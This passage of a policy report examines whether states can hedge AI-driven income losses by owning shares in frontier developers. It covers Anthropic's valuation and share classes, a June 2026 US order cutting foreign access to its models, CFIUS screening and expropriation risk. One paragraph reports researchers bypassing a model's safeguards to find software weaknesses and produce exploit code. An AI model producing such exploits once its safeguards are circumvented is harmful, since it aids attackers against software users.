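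A partial hedge is more realistic. GIC's 1 percent of Anthropic would pay $4.5 billion a year in the tenfold case, if GIC avoided further dilution. That would cover 18 percent of the imaginary country's loss, though Singapore's economy is somewhat larger than that country's. GIC paid $4.5 billion for the stake, so in this very optimistic case it would earn back the full price every year.

### Buying late

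GIC got those terms because it bought early. The same 5.6 percent of Anthropic would have been much cheaper in each previous funding round.

| Date | Valuation (US$ billion) | Price of 5.6% (US$ billion) | Growth needed to reach $15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 61.5 | 3.4 | 244 times |
| September 2025 | 183 | 10 | 82 times |
| February 2026 | 380 | 21 | 39 times |
| May 2026 | 965 | 54 | 16 times |
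| November 2026, offering price | 1,500 | 83 | 10 times |
| November 2026, end of first day | 1,750 | 97 | 9 times |

These prices leave out dilution, so an early buyer would have had to buy more than 5.6 percent to end up with that stake. An investor in March 2025 couldn't have bought much more than that, because the round raised only $3.5 billion. The low price also reflected risk. Some of Notable Capital's backers hesitated over its investment, the firm's largest in 25 years.

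The later price already includes much of what investors expect AI to do. If most of them expect AI to take over a lot of office work, the shares may earn only an ordinary return when it happens. A hedge bought in December 2026 therefore works best if AI goes much further than investors now expect, and it does less to offset a country's losses if those losses were widely expected.

### The autumn 2026 fall

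AI shares fell sharply just as they became easier to buy. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent and ended about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). The main American index of chip stocks did worse, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). The Business Times attributes the pressure on chipmakers and cloud companies to high valuations, the rising cost of AI infrastructure and the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has since returned.

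Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17 percent above the offering price, on a day when American indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*), then ended the second day at $88.91 (Zinner). By then, investors who got shares in the offering were 7 percent ahead, while those who bought at the opening had lost 20 percent.

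A stake as large as 5.6 percent is risky. At the opening price it would have cost $112 billion, and by the next evening it would have been worth nearly $23 billion less, almost as much as the yearly loss the country wanted to insure against. No country could have bought that much at the opening price.

The market had not recovered by early December. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December and closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026). That was slightly below its 5 November close. OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

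The hedge could still be a good idea despite a fall like this, because if AI disappoints, the country keeps the $25 billion a year that it expected to lose. But $83 billion is a very large sum to put at risk. If the shares halved, the country would lose $42 billion, or 8 percent of GDP, and its government would have to explain the loss to voters who had never seen the danger it was insuring against. A government that had borrowed to buy the shares might have to sell them while prices were low.

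### When AI succeeds and the hedge still fails

It would be worse for the country if AI took its income and the shares didn't rise. This could happen in several ways.

If the country invests in only one developer, a rival could win. Buying stakes in several developers reduces this risk but makes tenfold growth of the total investment less likely. If the country divides its $83 billion equally among five developers worth $1.5 trillion each and four fail, the fifth has to grow fifty-fold to pay the same $25 billion a year. It would then be worth $75 trillion, well over half of the world's current annual output. The winner might also be Chinese, and the known Gulf stakes in Chinese developers are far too small to make up for a national loss.

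Competition could also pass most of the gains to customers. Countries that mainly buy AI would then have less to insure against, but a country such as the Philippines, which sells call-centre and other office work abroad, could lose heavily. Foreign customers would save money by replacing Filipino workers with cheap AI, and the AI companies would earn too little for the country's shares in them to make up the lost wages.

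Suppliers, rather than AI developers, could take the profits. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. That is 60 percent of its value at the offering price. If Anthropic's revenue grows but most of it goes to chipmakers and cloud providers, a country that owns shares only in Anthropic will gain little. A country can hedge against this by also owning shares in the suppliers, as Norway does. But these companies are already so large that they are less likely to grow tenfold, so the hedge would cost more.

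## Whether ownership protects a country from being cut off

Even a hedge that pays out as planned only replaces lost income. If a hospital relies on a foreign model to read its scans, a dividend can't replace the model. The schemes differ most over whether a country that owns part of frontier AI can count on access to it. The US government tested this in June 2026, though it probably wasn't thinking about shareholders.

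### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It kept the model from the public because attackers could use the same ability. On 2 June it extended the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many provided critical infrastructure such as power, water and health care, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

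Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a press report naming fourteen of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was also about to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

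On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) says that, by several accounts, it was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

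Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026) had a computer message Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. The last reply came at 9:57 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

The government's letter didn't explain the danger in any detail. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find weaknesses in software. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic objected that less capable models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, but it obeyed the order. It then trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

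On 26 June the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

OpenAI had meanwhile run into a similar problem. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 and that the government had approved each by name. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to making this the normal way to release models, partly because it kept the best tools from partners abroad. After more government testing, OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July.

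According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licensing of new models. Anthropic had received a binding order, while OpenAI had agreed to a request. The legal difference matters in the United States, but a Dutch bank couldn't use the newest model in either case.

Between 26 and 30 June, most foreigners could not use the newest models from either Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI's best new model was about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability, so each company would otherwise have been a natural substitute for the other. Buying from two American developers, or buying shares in both, does not protect a country from being cut off by the government that regulates them.

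### What the shareholders could do about it

At least four foreign state funds owned part of Anthropic on 12 June: Singapore's GIC and Temasek, Abu Dhabi's MGX, and Qatar's QIA. Two weeks earlier, GIC had co-led the company's $65 billion funding round, in which Temasek and MGX also invested, according to GIC (2026). QIA had increased its stake in the same round, its third in a row, according to QIA (2026). Only the size of GIC's stake, about 1 percent, is public.

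None of the investor countries appears to have received an exemption. The order applied to any foreign national, and neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions special treatment for investors. An exemption would not have helped at first, because the company couldn't determine its users' nationalities. When the government began to restore access, it started with American organisations. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not among the fourteen countries named in the June expansion of Glasswing, although that list is incomplete.

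The shares didn't help because company law gives a shareholder rights only against the company and its directors, both of which have to obey the law. Even if GIC had owned every share in Anthropic and replaced the whole board on 13 June, the new directors would have faced the same order.

Amazon and Google owned far more of Anthropic than any foreign state did, and both sold Fable 5 through their cloud services, but they lost it too. If ownership didn't allow two of the most powerful companies in America to keep a model running, it wouldn't have allowed a foreign fund with a 1 percent stake to do so.

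Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November, so the funds made money on their shares in a year when people in their home countries temporarily lost access to the company's best models.

Still, the episode is only weak evidence about a more serious cut-off. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so few users can have suffered much. The government also seems to have been worried about a technical flaw, which Anthropic could fix with a better filter. A fix like that wouldn't end a cut-off imposed in a dispute over trade or defence.

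Americans also lost access, which gave American businesses a reason to want a quick solution. They might not have that reason next time, because a developer that can check users' nationality could obey a similar order by shutting out only foreigners, and American customers would hardly notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to make such checks.

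A much larger stake might bring more influence. Forethought lists investing in frontier companies as one way a middle power might secure access, along with hosting their data centres and using their AI widely. Foreign owners might make a company more willing to argue with its government, though Anthropic already wanted its foreign customers back and publicly objected to the order on the first day. Foreign shareholders might make more difference to decisions the company is free to make, such as which countries get a new model first or who gets computing time during a shortage.

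### Five other ways to secure access

Access to the best models may be worth more to most countries than shares. Forethought points out that most of the other things AI needs to create value are outside the United States, so much of the gain should go to other countries if they have access. A country could try to secure access in five ways.

| Guarantee | Who could break it | What breaking it would cost them |
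|---|---|---|
| A contract with a developer | The developer | Damages and lost customers |
| | The US government | Little directly, though American companies lose sales |
| A treaty | The president or Congress | Other members' trust, and whatever they gave in return |
| Model weights held abroad | The US government or the developer could stop updates, but not recall a usable copy | Lost licence fees and influence over the country |
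| Local compute | The US government could stop private models and new chips | Use of the data centres, and future chip sales |
| Control of a chokepoint | The United States, by developing another supplier or buying the existing one | Usually years of work and a great deal of money |

**Contracts** protect a customer well against the developer. They can fix prices, reserve computing time and require the company to keep older models available. But courts generally excuse a company from performing a contract when a new government order makes performance illegal, and the government doesn't have to compensate the customer.

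A careful buyer can at least limit what it loses. Suppose a health ministry pays $120 million a year for a model and loses access after three months. It would have to try to recover $90 million if it had paid for the whole year in advance, but would have no more than $10 million at risk if it paid monthly. A contract that also provided an older model as a backup would have left the buyer with a working model in June, because the order covered only the newest models.

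Settling in advance who the users are would also help. Anthropic could have restored service much more easily to a ministry whose staff used a separate, vetted system than to a country's entire public. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. A promise covering hospitals and power grids is easier to keep than one covering every citizen, and Washington is more likely to agree to it.

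**A treaty** could bind the US government, unlike a contract with Anthropic or OpenAI. No government appears to have obtained a treaty that guarantees access to frontier AI. Trade agreements usually allow countries to restrict exports for national security, the reason the US government gave in June. A useful treaty would have to narrow that exception, for example by exempting a list of public services from restrictions or ending any restriction after 60 days unless both governments renewed it.

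A requirement to give notice would be harder to win. If a model helps attackers break into banks, American officials won't want to leave it running for 30 days while they consult their allies. And as Bostrom notes, Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law.

The wording of an American promise matters less than what the United States would lose by breaking it. Under MacAskill's plan for a joint project, it would risk losing its partners' money, half of the computing power and the parts of the model weights that they hold. Under an ordinary technology agreement, it might face only complaints. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance says the period in which the United States can shape how AI spreads is short and probably getting shorter. If American officials agree, they have a reason to make binding promises now, before other countries have more suppliers to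 choose from.

**Weights held outside the United States** are the most reliable protection for a country's access to a model it already has. If the country also has its own chips and any keys needed to unlock the weights, it can keep running the model even if Washington orders it to stop. The United States can still withhold the next model, so the protection becomes less valuable as the old model falls behind. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A copy of Mythos would therefore have given a country an advantage for perhaps a year, though it would have remained useful for longer.

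Getting the weights would be hard, because sending them abroad is an export that the US government could forbid, and each additional copy gives spies another target. A developer might license an old model to a friendly government, but it would be very unlikely to hand over one it had released three days earlier. A copy of an older model would have made no difference in June, when the older models were still available to everyone, but it would be valuable if the United States cut a country off from all of them.

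Local compute lets a country keep running open-weight models after being cut off, but not private ones, because the June order covered foreign users wherever the servers were. Hosting the compute can also give the American developer a reason to side with the host country.

Forethought expects a developer with secure data centres abroad to have a stronger bargaining position with its own government. It cites the US government's threats against Anthropic when the company refused to allow its AI to be used for legal mass surveillance. Data centres abroad could help, but only if they held a large part of the developer's computing. Even then, its executives and most of its shareholders would probably be in the United States, where the government could fine or prosecute them. A company that shuts down its best product within five hours is therefore unlikely to defy an order because it has a data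 centre abroad.

**A chokepoint** lets a country retaliate against the United States for a cut-off, which the other four guarantees mostly don't. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all supply things that chipmakers need, yet their citizens lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Their governments had not made the supply of machines or materials conditional on access to AI, and the outage was far too short for them to start doing so.

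Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes export controls on ASML's machines as a "desperation move" that may not be in the economic interest of the Netherlands or the EU. A ban would hurt ASML immediately and chipmakers only gradually. No Dutch government would impose one over losing access to a chatbot for three weeks, but it might if the United States withheld AI for a year and Dutch companies were losing business to American ones.

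The threat would be more believable if the countries agreed in advance what would trigger it. The Netherlands could, for example, issue export licences that remain valid only while its hospitals and security agencies have access to American models. That would be a much smaller step than a total ban, and officials in Washington would know about it before they drafted an order cutting off access. They would also have a stronger reason to pay for an alternative to ASML, though building one would probably take many years.

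Leicht argued in early 2025 that economic ties are enough while AI is mainly a civilian technology, because both sides gain from trade. In Leicht's view, countries also need strategic leverage when they need near-frontier AI to defend themselves and the leading powers guard it as a military secret. The June order fits this argument reasonably well, because Anthropic's commercial interest in selling Fable 5 abroad had little influence once the government saw the model as a security risk.

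Some critics reject bargaining for access. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that tying Europe's industry to American frontier developers would lead to further capture by them. The proposals Caffarra attacks assume that Europe can't prosper without the best models, and would have it offer permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks for American data centres in return for access.

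Caffarra is right that a country becomes easier to threaten once its industry relies on American models. But refusing the bargain leaves that industry with less capable AI from the start. Which is worse depends on how much less capable that AI would be, and Caffarra and Leicht disagree more about this factual question than about strategy.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Suppose the country with a GDP of $500 billion gains 2 percent of GDP a year from using the best AI, and would gain 1.8 percent from open models. A year without the best AI would cost it 0.2 percent of GDP, or $1 billion. An interruption as long as the one in June would cost about $50 million. If open models would give it only 1 percent, the losses would be $5 billion for the year and about $250 million for the interruption.

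If the country expects a one-in-ten chance each year of being cut off for the whole year, its average loss is $100 million a year in the first case and $500 million in the second. At the prices in Leicht's budget, 10,000 local chips to run a licensed copy of a recent model would cost about $1 billion, or $200 million a year over five years, before electricity and the licence. If the chips prevented half the average loss, they would save $50 million a year in the first case and $250 million in the second. As insurance, they would be worth buying only if the frontier premium was large.

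Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment use the frontier premium and the speed of AI progress to describe four possible futures for middle powers. They define Chokepoint World as a combination of fast progress and a large premium. In this table, the combinations for the other three are inferred from their names. The last two columns are also this report's inference, because they apply a general analysis of national strategy to the investment schemes.

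| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Could reduce dependence | Would mainly bring income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A joint project agreed early, or access traded for chokepoint supplies | Shares in the leading companies |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A joint project, a coalition's own developer, or access deals that include weights | Shares in the leading companies |
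| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Chips and data centres at home, and shared compute for poorer countries | Shares, probably more in suppliers than in developers |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Modest local computing and the ability to switch suppliers | Shares, with fairly ordinary returns |

The two variables are connected because, as Winter-Levy and colleagues note, if progress comes from using ever more compute, AI could improve quickly while the leading country pulls further ahead. The world could also move from one scenario to another, so a country may have to choose a scheme before it knows which scenario it will face. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider chokepoints valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

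#### Chokepoint World

In this scenario, one company or a small group builds very advanced AI that others can't easily copy. The developers protect their methods and stop competitors from training on their models' answers, and export controls help the United States keep its lead in chips. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect the US government to restrict the best systems much more aggressively than it did in June, because those systems would have far greater military and hacking abilities.

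Shares would probably earn the most in this scenario, since a few companies would have little competition. A country that owned enough shares could become rich and still be unable to use the AI that produced its dividends. Its hospitals and factories would fall behind, and it would have trouble defending itself against a state with better AI. Selling the shares wouldn't solve this, because no one would be allowed to sell the country the models.

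A joint project could reduce dependence if its members signed the treaty before the gap became large, because the United States would have less reason to share later. Leicht's coalition developer would be most valuable in this scenario, but it would also be hardest to build, because the frontier would be moving quickly and the United States could refuse to sell it chips. A country that controls an important chokepoint would do better to trade its supplies for access. Data centres running open-weight models would keep basic services going, but the models would fall further behind every year.

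How strictly the United States restricted access would depend on whether AI was more valuable for military or economic purposes. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a great power can keep its models to itself if their value is mainly military. If their value is mainly economic, the country has to spread AI through its own economy to benefit from its lead, and ideally through its allies' economies too. Allies would then have better access, but as customers, and owning shares would make little difference.

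#### Tiered Access

If progress is slow but the premium remains large, the United States can sort countries and organisations into groups and give the best AI to the most trusted groups. Glasswing already worked somewhat like this, and Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted in May 2026 that access would become scarce and selective. In this scenario, a country's main aim is to get into the most trusted group and stay there.

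Shares would produce income but probably wouldn't give a country higher priority for access to frontier AI. The fourteen countries named in the Glasswing expansion were all friendly with the United States, and the three governments known to own Anthropic shares weren't among them. A treaty or military alliance looks more likely than an investment to secure access.

Slow progress makes several other schemes more attractive. A licensed copy of a model would stay close to the frontier for years, so negotiating for weights would be worth much more than in Chokepoint World. A coalition's developer would also have more time to catch up, as Airbus did.

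#### Transform or Die

If progress is fast and the premium for the best models is small, almost everyone can get very capable AI, and countries compete to reorganise their economies around it. The US government can't threaten them much by withholding a model if a free one is nearly as good. It can still threaten their supply of chips, which they need to run any model.

Trading capital for chips and data centres would reduce a country's dependence more than spending the same money on shares in a developer, because the country could use the computing to run each new open model. Shared compute could let countries that can't pay run these models too, provided they had engineers and reliable electricity. Building a frontier developer would be a poor investment, because its customers could switch to a cheaper model that was almost as good.

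Shares in AI developers might not even bring in much income, so a country that wants to hedge against lost jobs would probably do better with shares in chipmakers and cloud companies.

#### Adopt for Advantage

If progress is slow and the premium is small, AI is closer to an ordinary technology, and countries gain mainly by using it well. A cut-off like the one in June would be a nuisance, because an office that had prepared for it could move to another model within days. The office's software would matter more than its government's investments.

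A joint project or a $500 billion developer would be very hard to justify in this case. Governments would do more for their independence by requiring public services to work with several models and keeping enough local chips to run an open model in an emergency. They could still buy AI shares for their sovereign wealth funds, but would have to judge them like any other investment, by price and expected return.

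## Whether foreign owners would keep their profits and votes

A fund that buys AI shares as a hedge must still own them when AI becomes very valuable, but that is when the host government would have the most reason to take them. A company worth $15 trillion would be a tempting source of money. If the armed forces relied on its models, officials would also be reluctant to let shareholders make decisions about the models.

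The United States has never taken a frontier developer's shares from foreigners, so there is no direct precedent. But it has laws that let it restrict foreign owners, and in 2026 prominent American politicians called for the public to own part of the industry.

### How the United States screens foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury secretary chairs, looks for security risks in foreign purchases. It can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters for the business by any means, and it doesn't depend on owning a fixed percentage.

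Since 2018 CFIUS has also been able to review smaller investments in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier developer would probably qualify. These investments come under review if they give the investor any of the following:

- Access to technical information that isn't public.
- A seat on the board, a place there as an observer, or the right to nominate someone.
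- A part in decisions about the technology or data, beyond voting its shares.

| | Passive stake | Small stake with special rights | Controlling stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the investor has | At most 10 percent of the votes, and no wish for influence | Any of the rights listed above | Power over important decisions |
| Can CFIUS review it? | Normally not | Yes, in a sensitive business | Yes, in any business |
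| What CFIUS might demand | Nothing | No board seat, limits on information | A cap on ownership, limits on votes, or no deal |

Most filings are voluntary, but an investor that doesn't file may be ordered to sell years later. Filing is compulsory for some investments in companies with export-controlled technology, and when an investor at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government buys 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive business.

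A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. CFIUS can negotiate conditions, but only the president can forbid a deal or order a sale. Courts can require a fair procedure, though they won't review the president's judgment of the security risk.

GIC's 1 percent stake in Anthropic is small enough to count as passive if it came without special rights. A fund that bought 20 percent in ordinary voting shares, the most Bostrom's limit allows, would be well above the 10 percent threshold.

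### Rules for allied and Gulf investors

Qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from review of their non-controlling investments. Investors from Singapore, Japan, Norway and the Gulf states don't have this exemption.

The Treasury is preparing a faster route for more countries. In May 2025, it announced a pilot for investors from allies and partners, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Under this programme, CFIUS vets investors before they propose a particular deal. In September, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that an American official expected to introduce the full version in 2027.

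The Known Investor Program's main benefit is speed. Joining is voluntary, doesn't guarantee approval and doesn't remove any duty to file (HSF Kramer, *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). To qualify, investors would need a history of dealing with CFIUS, a clean record and few ties to adversary countries, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* (2026).

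Gulf funds may find the last requirement the hardest to meet. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program* reports that investors would have to disclose their partners and business in adversary countries, and where they get hardware and software. For example, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Saudi Aramco's fund would have to explain their shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, respectively.

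The programme grew out of a February 2025 directive in which President Trump also welcomed passive investment from every country. He described this as investment without board seats, managerial influence or access to private technology. A foreign state can therefore get a share of the profits fairly easily, but the United States becomes much more cautious when that state also wants influence.

### Who controls the votes at Anthropic

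Even a fund that satisfies CFIUS may get very little influence over Anthropic because of how the company divides its votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
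| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |

Shareholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors in the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and are supposed to help it balance profit against its public purpose. According to Zinner, the existing trustees choose new ones, so shareholders can't replace them.

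The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares in addition to the Class F share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). By a rough calculation, this brings their total vote to at least 57 percent. If GIC's 1 percent is all in Class A, it carries about three quarters of 1 percent of the general vote.

Anthropic warned investors that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Issuing more stock doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1 percent either. But there are two situations in which other shareholders' votes could matter:

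- **The founders disagree.** If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A large group of foreign funds might then decide the result.
- **The founders leave.** The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four.

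Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Until then, he thinks the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Foreign shareholders would not have a reliable say in either case.

Some scholars worry that such guardians could harm investors without helping the public. According to Fortune (2026), they call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream company whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission.

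A foreign fund with Class A shares can still sell them whenever it likes. Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would damage that class's rights. A shareholder with at least $2 million of stock can also sue if the directors neglect their duty to balance profit with the public benefit.

But the fund can't choose a director, demand a dividend or stop the company from issuing more shares. It can influence which countries get a new model first only by persuading the people who decide.

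Control is similarly concentrated at other developers. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders have just over half at its parent company, Alphabet. At OpenAI, which is still private, the non-profit appoints the directors of the business.

Weak voting rights may not hurt a country that only wants income. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that American technology companies that listed with several share classes since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that weak voting rights raise returns, because founders of the most promising companies can more easily insist on keeping control.

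### How a government could take the value

The table applies several measures to GIC's stake, worth about $15 billion at the offering price.

| Measure | What GIC would have afterwards | Would American shareholders lose too? |
|---|---|---|
| Forced sale by foreigners, 20% below the market price | $12 billion in cash | No |
| Nationalisation at the market price | $15 billion in cash | They would also lose any future growth |
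| A tax that takes half of all shares | Shares worth $7.5 billion | Yes, but their government would get the shares |
| A permanent extra tax that takes half of after-tax profits | Shares worth perhaps $7.5 billion | Yes, but their government would get the money |
| Free new shares for the government, equal to 10% of existing ones | Shares worth $13.6 billion | Yes, but their government would get the shares |
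| A freeze on a foreign state's assets | Shares that it can't sell | No |

**Nationalisation** could ruin a hedge, although it looks harmless in the table because the Constitution requires fair compensation. The country in the earlier example paid $83 billion for shares that would bring in $25 billion a year after tenfold growth. If the government nationalises the company when its value has only doubled, the country gets $167 billion. It makes a good profit, but $167 billion at 4 percent interest earns less than $7 billion a year. The country would then have to find other AI shares that could still grow as much.

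**A forced sale** has the same problem, and hurried sellers often get a poor price. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. When the deal closed in January 2026, the main buyers included Abu Dhabi's MGX and the American firms Oracle and Silver Lake, so a friendly foreign state can also profit from a forced sale.

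**A special tax** is harder to challenge than seizure because courts rarely treat a tax as a taking that requires compensation. A tax on the shares themselves would be easier to challenge than one on profits, because shareholders could argue that it was really a seizure or that it broke the constitutional rule on dividing direct taxes among the states.

Dilution doesn't reduce the value of existing owners' stakes if new investors pay a fair price. If a company worth $1.5 trillion issues 10 percent more shares and sells them for $150 billion, GIC's stake falls from 1 percent to 0.91 percent, but the company is now worth $1.65 trillion, so the stake is still worth $15 billion. Existing owners lose value when someone gets new shares free or at a discount.

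In August 2025, the US government took nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. That was below the market price, and the government paid with grants it had already awarded the company. The deal left every other shareholder with a smaller percentage of Intel.

The main danger for a country that may fall out with the United States is that its stake would be frozen. Washington and its allies froze much of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, and in 2024 Congress authorised the president to confiscate the part held in the United States. The constitutional promise of compensation would do little to reassure a state in that position.

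A government can also reduce the value of shares without taking them. After the June order, Fortune (2026) observed that investors had to consider that the government was willing to switch off Anthropic's main product overnight. Bostrom notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders first, in extreme cases at controlled prices. If the government took a fifth of a developer's $100 billion in annual sales at half price, the developer would lose $10 billion a year.

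American arms companies are subject to similar powers. They protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. Bostrom thinks AI companies will find this harder because they employ few people for their size and because voters may blame them for job losses.

### American proposals for a public stake

On 1 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund that would receive half of the big AI companies' stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The companies would have to hand over the shares, so the plan is often called a 50 percent stock tax. About seven in ten Americans supported the idea in a survey that month, according to Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

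The plan would treat foreign and American shareholders alike, but only Americans would benefit from the fund. At Anthropic's offering price, half the company is worth $750 billion, or about $2,200 for each American. Singapore would lose $7.5 billion of GIC's stake, or more than $1,200 for each of its inhabitants.

If Congress passed such a tax after a country had bought its hedge, the country would own half as much as it had planned. To allow for this, the country in the earlier example would have to spend $167 billion instead of $83 billion at the same share price. The shares would probably be cheaper if investors expected the tax, but investors can't have thought it very likely if they were paying $83 a share.

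OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would let Americans share in the returns from AI. Altman has suggested a government stake of 5 percent in the company. If the government received that stake free, an owner of 1 percent of OpenAI would lose about $430 million at the March valuation, far less than under Sanders's plan.

The Trump administration also seems willing to own AI shares. Schena reports that it has made about 30 investments in companies since January 2025, totaling $27 billion, and that Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support extending this to AI. Schena asks whether the government would buy the shares or get them through a tax or some other arrangement. This is the most important question for foreign owners, since a purchase at the market price wouldn't hurt them.

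The high price makes a purchase less likely. At the offering price, 5 percent of Anthropic would cost $75 billion, almost three times as much as all 30 deals combined. A government that wanted a large stake would be tempted to demand cheap shares in return for contracts or permits.

Public ownership could also help foreign shareholders a little. If the US government owned half the industry, it would lose money whenever it imposed a punitive tax or blocked profitable exports. But it could still use its stake to get cheaper AI for Americans, and foreign shareholders would bear part of the cost.

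None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. They show that taking a large part of these companies is popular even before AI has put very many people out of work, but they don't show that expropriation is likely.

### How the United States taxes foreign governments

For now, American tax law treats foreign governments better than private foreign investors. A private foreign investor normally pays 30 percent tax on American dividends, or often 15 percent if their country has a tax treaty with the United States. Section 892 of the tax code exempts foreign governments from tax on dividends and interest from American securities. Both usually pay no American tax on profits from selling shares.

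The company still pays tax before it distributes anything. If it makes $100 billion and pays the 21 percent federal rate, it can distribute $79 billion. An owner of 1 percent then receives:

| Owner | Dividend after US tax |
|---|---|
| A foreign government's fund | $790 million |
| Private investors from a country with a 15% treaty rate | $672 million |
| Private investors from a country with no tax treaty | $553 million |

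Singapore has no income tax treaty with the United States, so GIC keeps about 43 percent more of each dividend than a Singaporean who owns the same shares. This gives states another reason to invest on their people's behalf.

The exemption doesn't cover income from running a business, so a Gulf fund that operated a data centre in Texas would pay tax on what it earned there. The exemption also doesn't cover dividends from a company that the foreign government controls, for example by owning half of it.

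Congress can also change the exemption, and state funds could lose it over a dispute unrelated to AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill whose Section 899 would have removed it for governments of countries with taxes that Washington considered unfair to American companies. Congress dropped the section a few weeks later, after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of a global minimum tax.

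### Which of Bostrom's protections exist

Bostrom suggests several ways to reassure investors that they will keep their property. Some of these protections already exist, but the strongest do not.

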